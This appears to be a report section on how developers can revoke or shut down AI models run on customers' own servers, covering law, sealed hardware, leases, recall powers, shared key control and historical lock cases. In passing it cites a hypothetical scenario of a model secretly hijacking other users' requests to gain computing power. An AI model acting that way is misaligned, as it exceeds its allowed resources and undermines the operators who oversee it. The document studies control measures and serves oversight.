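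An expert can identify an unmodified copy of a model by comparing two files, but proving use is much harder if the customer has changed the model. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* discusses a lawsuit in which xAI accused former employees of taking its source code before joining OpenAI. Showing that the code contributed to an OpenAI model might require deep access to OpenAI's systems, training data and weights. A student model trained on the sealed model's answers would raise the same difficulty.

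Copyright offers useful remedies, including orders to destroy unlawful copies, but it may not protect weights. American copyright requires a human author, and a training program calculates the weights automatically. A developer can argue that its engineers chose the data and the design. The customer can respond that nobody chose the individual numbers, and that they work more like a machine part than a piece of writing. Copyright protects the serving software more clearly because people wrote at least some of it, but a customer can delete that software and run the weights in other software, such as vLLM.

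The same doubt affects the American ban on breaking digital locks, the anti-circumvention law that Denuvo's company invoked against voices38. The ban applies to locks that control access to a copyrighted work. If weights aren't copyrighted, the developer would have to argue that the lock also protected its software.

The lock must also actually control access. In 2004 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by the printer maker Lexmark over chips that bypassed a check on its toner cartridges. The check stopped Lexmark's printer program from running, but anyone who owned the printer could read the program straight from its memory. A licence check around unencrypted weights has the same weakness. A claim over encrypted weights in a TEE is much stronger, and it doesn't fail merely because someone broke the encryption.

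This claim might not deter a large customer much. If the developer can't prove a bigger loss, the standard award is $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and a customer needs to extract a model only once. Wilful violations for profit can also bring criminal penalties, but a prosecutor decides whether to seek them.

### Orders to destroy models

US authorities have been ordering companies to destroy trained models since 2019, though for a different offence. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces these orders to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency. The FTC found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived Facebook users to collect their data, and ordered the company to delete the data and any algorithms derived even partly from it.

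Similar orders followed against the photo app Everalbum, the company formerly called Weight Watchers, the camera maker Ring, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and several others. The orders vary in strictness. Ring could keep a model if deleting it was technically infeasible. The FTC didn't make Amazon delete existing models trained on children's voice recordings, and only restricted later use of the recordings. The Rite Aid order comes closest to revocation because Rite Aid also had to tell other companies to delete any images of its customers they had received, along with anything they had built from those images.

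When Wilf-Townsend wrote, no court had yet ruled on whether deleting a model was an appropriate remedy; the FTC's orders came from its own cases and settlements. The *New York Times* has asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI's models that include its articles, under the Copyright Act's provision for destroying the means of making unlawful copies. Courts already order people to destroy ordinary files, as happened to a company's former general counsel (Ferguson, 2025, *Ex-GC Ordered To Destroy Files In Trade Secret Dispute*).

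Wilf-Townsend mainly objects that deletion can be wildly disproportionate. Under the FTC's wording, a company could lose a model worth billions because a tiny fraction of its training data was unlawful. He wants courts to consider the company's culpability, the hardship on each side and whether a milder remedy would be enough.

That objection is much weaker against a customer who keeps a revoked model, since the customer has no right to any of it and the developer still has the original. It has some force if a hospital has spent a year training the model further on its own records. Mistral's terms would require the hospital to destroy that customised version too. A court that weighed hardship might give the hospital time to switch to another model.

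### When the vendor's own switch is unlawful

A developer that disables a customer's software can be sued for it. In *Rubicon v United Paints*, an English case about events in 1989, the computer supplier Rubicon and its customer United Paints disagreed about whether the price included moving data from the old system. With £8,748.86 still unpaid, someone from Rubicon secretly installed a time lock, which Rubicon activated in June. According to Pinsent Masons' *Rubicon Computer Systems Limited v United Paints Limited*, the system became useless, and Rubicon didn't admit what it had done until late July. The Court of Appeal held that the lock breached United Paints' right to use what it had bought without interference, which English law calls quiet possession. Cohere and Mistral both disclaim any similar promise of "quiet enjoyment" in their terms.

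American courts have also objected to hidden switches. In 1988, a federal court in Oklahoma stopped a vendor from using a switch it had never disclosed to the customer. Later, in *North Texas Preventive Imaging v. Eisenberg*, a vendor secretly put disabling code for medical imaging software on an update disk to force the customer into a new licence. According to Control Global, the customer sued under the federal computer-fraud statute, which is aimed at people who spread malware, and the court allowed the claim to proceed.

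A vendor whose contract allowed remote shutoff did much better. Quimbee's *American Computer Trust Leasing v. Jack Farrell Implement Co* describes two farm-equipment dealers who licensed software from ADP. When the dealers stopped paying, ADP turned the software off remotely. A court in Minnesota found in 1991 that the contracts gave ADP the right to do so.

In 1999 a group that drafts model laws for American states tried to set rules for remotely disabling software in the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, which only Virginia and Maryland adopted. The act calls remote disabling after a cancelled licence "electronic self-help", by analogy with a lender who repossesses a car without going to court. McDonald (2000), in *Protecting Your Corporate Client Against the Pitfalls of UCITA*, thought the analogy was faulty because a missed car payment is easy to verify, while software disputes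 are usually about what the licence permits. She argued that a customer whose business depends on the program may pay money it doesn't owe to keep it running, and that a criminal or a disgruntled former employee of the vendor could exploit the disabling mechanism.

The drafters later banned self-help, but Virginia has kept a version that allows it under strict conditions. The Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help* requires the customer to agree to the switch separately from the rest of the licence. Before using the switch, the vendor must give 45 days' notice and describe the alleged breach, and the customer can use that time to ask a court to block the shutdown. Self-help is illegal in mass-market sales and in any case where the vendor has reason to know that it would seriously harm public health or safety, so disabling a hospital's model this way could be illegal. Maryland's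 version also gives the customer a chance to correct the breach before the vendor cancels the licence (Justia's *Maryland Commercial Law Section 22-816*).

These rules fit unpaid bills much better than dangerous models. A developer that finds a serious flaw may want to disable every copy that evening, and the customer may have done nothing wrong. A dishonest customer whose server produces 57,600 answers a day could also use the 45 days' warning to generate another 2.6 million for training a replacement.

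A lease that expires automatically is much safer for the developer. The Code of Virginia's *Electronic regulation of performance* treats automatic restraints separately and allows one that stops the software when the contract's stated term ends. A vendor can't use this rule to punish a breach, but according to FindLaw's *Electronic regulation of performance*, refusing to prevent or reverse an authorised restraint doesn't count as self-help.

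The outcome is less clear if a hospital's three-year contract relies on 72-hour leases and the developer stops renewing them in the second year because of an alleged breach. The developer has only withheld a renewal, but the hospital's model has stopped in the middle of a paid term. A judge might well treat that as self-help. A careful developer would describe the lease in the contract, list the reasons for refusing a renewal, and get the hospital's separate agreement to those terms.

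Customers' lawyers will look for hidden disabling functions. McDonald's model contract requires the vendor to promise that the software contains no undisclosed key, time-out or other function that could restrict its use. A vendor that signed this promise and then shipped a secret heartbeat would be in breach even if it never disabled anything. Cohere's terms at least openly reserve the right to include measures that verify or prevent unauthorised use.

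### Withdrawal and recall by public authorities

Governments can order a model off the market. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. These powers took effect in August 2026. A provider that fails to comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

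The act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning products built on models. Withdrawal aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, so it does not affect copies already installed. Recall covers those copies and includes any measure that aims to get the system returned, taken out of service or disabled.

A provider with a key broker and short leases could carry out most of a recall itself, while one that delivered readable weights could only write to its customers and ask for certificates. The word "aims" suggests that an honest but incomplete effort might be enough, though a regulator could still ask why the provider had shipped a model it couldn't disable. National authorities can also act directly against organisations that use a risky AI system, including a customer that ignores the provider's letter.

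American lawmakers have been reluctant to require developers to do things they can't. California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but only of models and derivatives that they controlled. Supporters of open-weight models had complained that nobody could shut down a published copy. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and the AI safety law that California passed a year later doesn't require a shutdown capability.

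The limit is sensible, but it could discourage developers from keeping a way to revoke their models. A developer that keeps a working switch on customers' machines arguably still controls those copies and would have to be ready to use it, while one that hands over readable weights and keeps no control would have no such duty.

### Customers the courts can't reach

A government that refuses to give up a model is in a much stronger position than a company. If an American agency infringes a copyright, the owner can sue for compensation in a special federal court but can't get an order stopping the use. British courts generally can't grant an injunction against a foreign state unless it has agreed in writing. A developer could perhaps negotiate such an agreement with a ministry buying a self-hosted model, but a defence ministry seems unlikely to let a foreign judge decide which of its systems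 run.

Private customers can also be beyond a court's reach. A company in a country that doesn't enforce foreign judgments can ignore a court order from Paris or Toronto, unless it has assets or executives elsewhere. Cohere partly addresses this in advance with terms that forbid use from Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria, and let it add other places. This doesn't help if a customer in a friendly country later comes under new ownership or that country's government switches alliances.

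Even in the United States, a customer's bankruptcy can delay a developer's attempt to end its licence. The law generally freezes action against a bankrupt company's property, so the developer may need the court's permission, despite a clause like Cohere's that makes insolvency grounds for termination.

### Why contracts work on most customers

Most buyers of self-hosted models are nothing like this. Sacra's *Cohere Earns 85% From Private Deployments* names Oracle, the bank RBC, Fujitsu and LG among Cohere's customers, and describes multi-year contracts. These companies have known addresses, money to pay a judgment, and regulators or shareholders who would react badly to a court order against the company.

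Customers also have little to gain from keeping a revoked model. A bank that does so saves one licence fee but runs a system that gets no fixes and that its own lawyers have told it to delete. Cohere's partners don't have to support a customer that falls more than two updates behind, so even a paying customer has to keep updating to be sure of support.

Keeping a revoked model in everyday use is also harder to hide than a one-off hardware attack, because dozens or thousands of employees see its answers and someone has to justify the GPU spending to the finance department. A small team using the model for one private purpose is much easier to hide, so a developer worried about that has to rely on hardware protections.

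## What does a partial power to revoke accomplish?

Most customers give up a revoked model because their contracts require it, and sealed hardware stops some of the others from running it. Together, these measures let a developer revoke most copies but not all. How much that helps depends on why the developer wants the model switched off and who has it.

### Four reasons and three kinds of customer

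Suppose a developer delivers a model sealed inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), with a 72-hour lease. The table shows how well revocation would work with cooperative, careless (or hacked) and hostile customers.

| Reason to revoke | Cooperative customer | Careless or hacked customer | Hostile customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous flaw | Works within hours, unless the customer can't manage without the model | Works within 72 hours, unless an intruder already has the weights | Works within 72 hours, unless the customer has extracted the weights |
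| Misuse | Works within hours of discovery | Works within 72 hours of discovery, but an intruder may go unnoticed for months | Often comes too late, because the customer can hide the misuse or extract the weights first |
| Theft of the machines | Works at the next start-up, once the customer reports the theft | Works at the next start-up, but the report may come late | Fails if the customer extracted the weights before staging the theft |
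| Non-payment or sanctions | Works on the agreed date | Works within 72 hours, and often leads to payment | Works only if the customer hasn't extracted the weights or trained a replacement |

At an air-gapped site with 120-day leases, the 72 hours become up to 120 days.

Misuse is the hardest reason for revoking a model to act on, because the developer can't see what customers ask a self-hosted model. The developer would probably hear about misuse from an employee, a journalist or the police, and the harm may already be done by then.

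Theft is the easiest case for revocation. Thieves have to unplug a server to carry it away, which clears the key and the readable weights from its memory. When they plug the server in again, the developer only has to refuse its one request for a key. An air-gapped server is less safe because thieves who can break its TEE could recover the key stored on its disk.

A delay in revoking a model matters least when the customer hasn't paid, since three extra days of use are worth less than 1 percent of a year's fee. Sanctions are a harder case because governments often threaten them long before imposing them, which gives the customer time to extract the weights.

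The value of stopping most copies also depends on the type of harm. Suppose 100 customers run a model and revocation stops 97 of the copies. If a flaw makes the model recommend wrong drug doses, the harm grows with the number of users, so revocation prevents roughly 97 percent of it. But suppose the model can help someone build a biological weapon. If each of the three remaining customers has a 5 percent chance of attempting this and each of the other 97 has a 0.01 percent chance, revocation lowers the expected number of attempts only from 0.16 to 0.15.

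### The harvesters taken from Melitopol

In 2022 Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, an occupied Ukrainian city, according to a CNN report summarised by the German broadcaster DW. They moved the machines 1,100 kilometres to Chechnya, where GPS located them. The thieves could not use the combine harvesters because remotely activated anti-theft locks had disabled them.

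The lock hindered thieves whom no contract or Ukrainian court could have stopped. They had the machines and plenty of time, but apparently nobody who could get around the lock, though they may have found someone later. Some experts thought the software could be hacked, and American farmers were already using pirated Ukrainian versions of Deere's software to avoid its repair restrictions. The account also came from an unnamed source soon after the theft, so it is weak evidence of how long the lock held.

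The thieves could still sell the harvesters for parts, just as someone who steals an AI server can sell its GPUs. The server's owner would lose the hardware, but the developer mainly wants to protect the model.

A remote command has to reach a machine to lock it, so thieves who blocked the signal early enough might have kept the harvesters working. A server that needs a new key after losing power doesn't have this weakness.

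### The trains that stopped in Poland

Locks on Polish trains failed against people with a stronger reason to break them and the money to hire experts. In 2022, according to Railway Technology, four Impuls trains belonging to Lower Silesian Railways would not start. Newag made the trains, but the railway had sent them to an independent workshop, SPS. More than half of the railway's Impuls trains were eventually out of service, and it had to change its timetable. RAILTARGET, a railway news site, reports that SPS faced a penalty of several thousand złoty for each day of delay.

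SPS hired three members of the hacking group Dragon Sector, who got the trains running after two months of analysis, according to *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. They found code that disabled a train under certain conditions. Woźniak's *Newag admits* describes locks that depended on whether the train was at an independent workshop or had stood still for more than 21 days. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* adds that a lock could also be triggered by replacing certain parts with ones whose serial numbers the manufacturer hadn't approved. The researchers examined 29 trains from several operators and found locks in 24.

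They unlocked the trains by changing values in the memory where the controllers store their settings. They did not change the program because a modified version would have needed a new safety certificate before the trains could legally run. One train, 31WE-015, therefore kept a date-based lock, which disables it from 21 to 30 November and from 21 to 31 December each year.

Newag denies creating the locks. It sued SPS and the researchers for copyright infringement and demanded almost six million złoty (about €1.4 million). Newag (2025) also argues that unauthorised interference endangers passengers, and that operators should immediately withdraw any affected train until a company licensed to use the control software has checked it.

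The researchers' defence may rest partly on a ruling by the European Union's highest court. The ruling lets a lawful purchaser decompile a program (convert it back into readable code) to correct errors, even if this means disabling a function that stops the program from working properly. Newag counters that the researchers corrected no errors because they only changed stored values. A hospital whose AI model stopped during a paid term might cite the same ruling against the developer, especially if the contract didn't mention the lock.

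A former AI customer with a valuable business to protect has more in common with SPS than with the thieves in Chechnya. It can keep the machine on its own premises, openly hire specialists and spend months trying to defeat the lock. But the train locks relied on settings that the owner could edit. Sealed hardware is harder to defeat because the customer would have to break the TEE or forge its evidence. Certification may also deter some customers, since a hospital can't casually alter software that a regulator has approved for treating patients.

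### Correcting a model instead of shutting it down

Safety researchers mostly treat shutdown as the last of several ways to deal with a dangerous model. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five kinds of correction for hosted models, and a developer could adapt most of them to a sealed model on a customer's server.

| Correction | Example on a hosted model | Equivalent on a customer's server |
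|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block one account, or keep only approved users | Withhold one customer's key |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Put a meter in the approved software |
| Restrict abilities | Filter dangerous answers | Approve only software that includes the filter |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications | Ban them in the contract, with little chance of seeing violations |
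| Shut down | Take the model off the market | Stop releasing keys and renewing leases |

The developer can apply most of these restrictions to a hosted model within minutes, but a new filter or meter on a customer's server has to wait for an update and a restart. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models because such restrictions are largely unenforceable on them. They advise developers to keep control over access and to require any partner that has the weights to carry out corrections.

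They also want developers to decide in advance what would trigger a correction and who could order it. In one of their scenarios, a model secretly hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power. An automatic limit on bad answers cuts off everyone except essential users, and the head of the security team then shuts the model down without waking the chief executive. If the model ran on customers' servers, the security team would see none of the bad answers unless customers reported them.

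Newer work suggests that hosted models are becoming easier to manage. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists procedures that platforms can document for limiting use, suspending a customer, retiring a version and shutting down the whole service. OpenAI, for example, gives customers notice before it retires a model. A model on a customer's server has no retirement date unless it runs on a lease or its contract sets one.

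Once readable copies have spread, the remaining options are extreme. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that shutting down AI systems is relatively straightforward while they are confined to data centres. For cases where many copies are on consumer hardware, it suggests research into measures such as switching off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic weapons. If the weights leak only to a limited group, *The Closing Window* (2026) says authorities might still stop them from spreading, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made further copies. A developer should therefore act while the weights are still sealed, even if it is not yet certain that the model is dangerous.

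### Could controlled chips make wider access safer?

Gomes argues that governments should put controls in the chips that run models instead of mainly restricting who can get the weights. If chips enforced rules about how people used them, developers could share weights more widely with less risk.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting an AI chip, its memory and a second processor inside a sealed enclosure. The second processor inspects everything going to and from the AI chip and enforces the rules. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the second processor wipes its secret keys. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

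This would make the memory much harder to tap than on current servers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also calls for accurate timekeeping, a way to enforce rules without destroying the chip, and protection against an owner who openly tries to disable the controls.

Gomes proposes three initial rules: chips would keep signed records of large training runs, the most capable models would run only on approved machines that prevent copying, and hardware would check in periodically. A missed check-in would reduce what the chip could do instead of shutting it down immediately.

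The argument is reasonable for sealed weights but much weaker for readable ones, because a customer can run those on an older chip without controls. Gomes accepts that such chips will stay in use for years and compares the transition to the phase-out of leaded petrol. Each old car adds a little pollution, so the comparison suits harms that grow with the number of users, but it fits poorly for a model that could help with a biological weapon, because a few old chips may be enough to run it.

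A narrower version of the argument already applies to current hardware. A developer that refuses to give a hospital readable weights might deliver a sealed model instead. The hospital would get a better model than it otherwise could, and the developer would accept a small risk of extraction.

### Customers who choose a model without a switch

Customers who dislike the switch can use an openly published model instead. Gomes notes that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had more than two million public models by 2025, and that free tools can run compressed versions on consumer hardware. O'Brien and colleagues worry that a developer that withdraws its model will be punished for its caution by losing customers to less careful rivals.

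The customers most likely to leave for open models are presumably those who expect the developer to cut them off. Their leaving could make the developer's power to revoke look more effective than it is. If the three hostile customers in the earlier example chose open models, the developer could revoke all 97 remaining copies, but the hostile customers would have models that nobody can revoke. Any safety benefit would come from those models being less capable, so it would be small if they were almost as good as the developer's.

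### When a switch encourages riskier releases

A developer that believes it can withdraw a model may release it with less testing. O'Brien and colleagues warn that competition could encourage companies to play down risks before release and rely too much on later corrections. They found mixed evidence, with some companies delaying releases for safety tests and others rushing products to market.

Suppose revocation would prevent half of the expected harm from a model. If the developer then accepts three times as much risk at release, the expected harm is 50 percent higher than it would have been without the power to revoke. That power reduces expected harm only if the developer takes less than twice the original risk.

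A developer can guard against this by assuming that revocation will fail with hostile customers. Before selling a model to a state laboratory, for example, it could consider whether it would accept the laboratory keeping the weights forever. If not, it shouldn't deliver the model just because the contract includes a 72-hour lease.

### A switch that someone else can trip

A system for revoking a hospital's model can also shut it down by mistake. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a model could cause deaths in some industries, and that a badly set alarm could cause a safe model to be withdrawn or produce so many false warnings that staff begin to ignore them. The locks on the Polish trains, whoever wrote them, are a practical example, since they left passengers without trains because of conditions that had nothing to do with safety.

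An attacker who took over a key broker could refuse keys to every hospital at once and demand a ransom. The attacker wouldn't need to break in if flooding the broker with traffic could keep it offline until the leases ran out. With a 72-hour lease renewed daily, hospitals would have at least 48 hours to find another solution.

Governments can also order a developer to use the switch. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend access to two hosted models, released to the public three days earlier, for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The company couldn't separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a classifier to block some of what the models could do.

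If a similar order covered lease renewals, a European hospital with a 72-hour lease would lose its model by 15 June and might not get it back for another 16 days. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted the process to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A foreign hospital might reasonably want more protection than such a process would give it.

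### Staged shutdown

A developer can reduce the harm from a shutdown by narrowing what the model does before stopping it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping access for approved, safety-critical customers while moving everyone else to an older model. Other fallbacks include ordinary software and human operators. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a similar approach for AI agents, which act on someone's behalf. If ending an agent's authority would cause significant loss, its owner would narrow it instead, following notice periods agreed in advance.

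The developer could give a hospital an older model alongside the new one and, if something goes wrong, renew only the older model's lease. The older model should use a separate broker, or the same attack could disable both. The developer has to set this up in advance, because a hospital can't install and test a replacement overnight.

Exempting essential customers from a shutdown can be dangerous. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company cuts off even its approved customers because attackers could break into their accounts and continue the misuse. Staged shutdown therefore suits a model that gives unreliable medical advice better than one that gives attackers immediate help with a weapon.

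### Sharing control of the broker

A developer can divide the power to renew leases among several people or organisations, so that no single one can misuse it. If any k of n keyholders can approve a renewal, it takes this many refusals to stop the model:

refusals needed = n − k + 1

Suppose there are five keyholders: two at the developer, one at the hospital, one at a health regulator and one at an independent auditor. If a renewal needs three signatures, three keyholders have to refuse before the model stops, so the developer can't revoke it alone. If a renewal needs four signatures, the developer's two keyholders can revoke the model by themselves, but it could also stop by accident if any two keyholders are ill or offline.

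How many people should have to agree before a model is revoked depends on whether revoking it wrongly or failing to revoke it would do more harm. In Toyota's factories, any worker on the line can pull a cord to pause production, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest this as a possible template for shared authority over AI. It makes sense where a pause does little harm. A hospital that relies on the model for urgent care would probably want several people to agree first.

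Shared control also needs protection from governments. Five keyholders in one country could all receive the same order, so a foreign customer would want some of them elsewhere. The developer would then have to accept that a foreign government might order those keyholders to keep renewing.

### Escrow and drills

Escrow means leaving something with an independent company, which releases it only under agreed conditions. It can reassure a hospital that its model will keep working if the developer goes bankrupt. But leaving the decryption key in escrow would create another place where someone could steal it. It would be safer to give the escrow company only the power to sign short renewals for software the developer has already approved.

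The contract would have to distinguish a developer that has disappeared from one that has deliberately stopped renewing. For example, the escrow company might act only after two weeks without contact from the developer, and never after receiving a signed revocation notice. The hospital's ordinary lease would have to last longer than two weeks, or the model would stop before the escrow company could help.

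Plans like these need practice. O'Brien and colleagues recommend written response plans and training for the staff who would carry them out. A hospital and developer could let the lease expire on a spare server one weekend, then time how long the model takes to stop, check whether the key is gone, and see how well doctors manage with the fallback. They should also test restarting the model, because they will have to do so after a false alarm.

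Practice may also make developers more willing to revoke a model when they need to. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues fear that companies will hesitate once customers rely heavily on their models. A developer has less reason to hesitate if it has already seen a hospital get through a weekend without its model.
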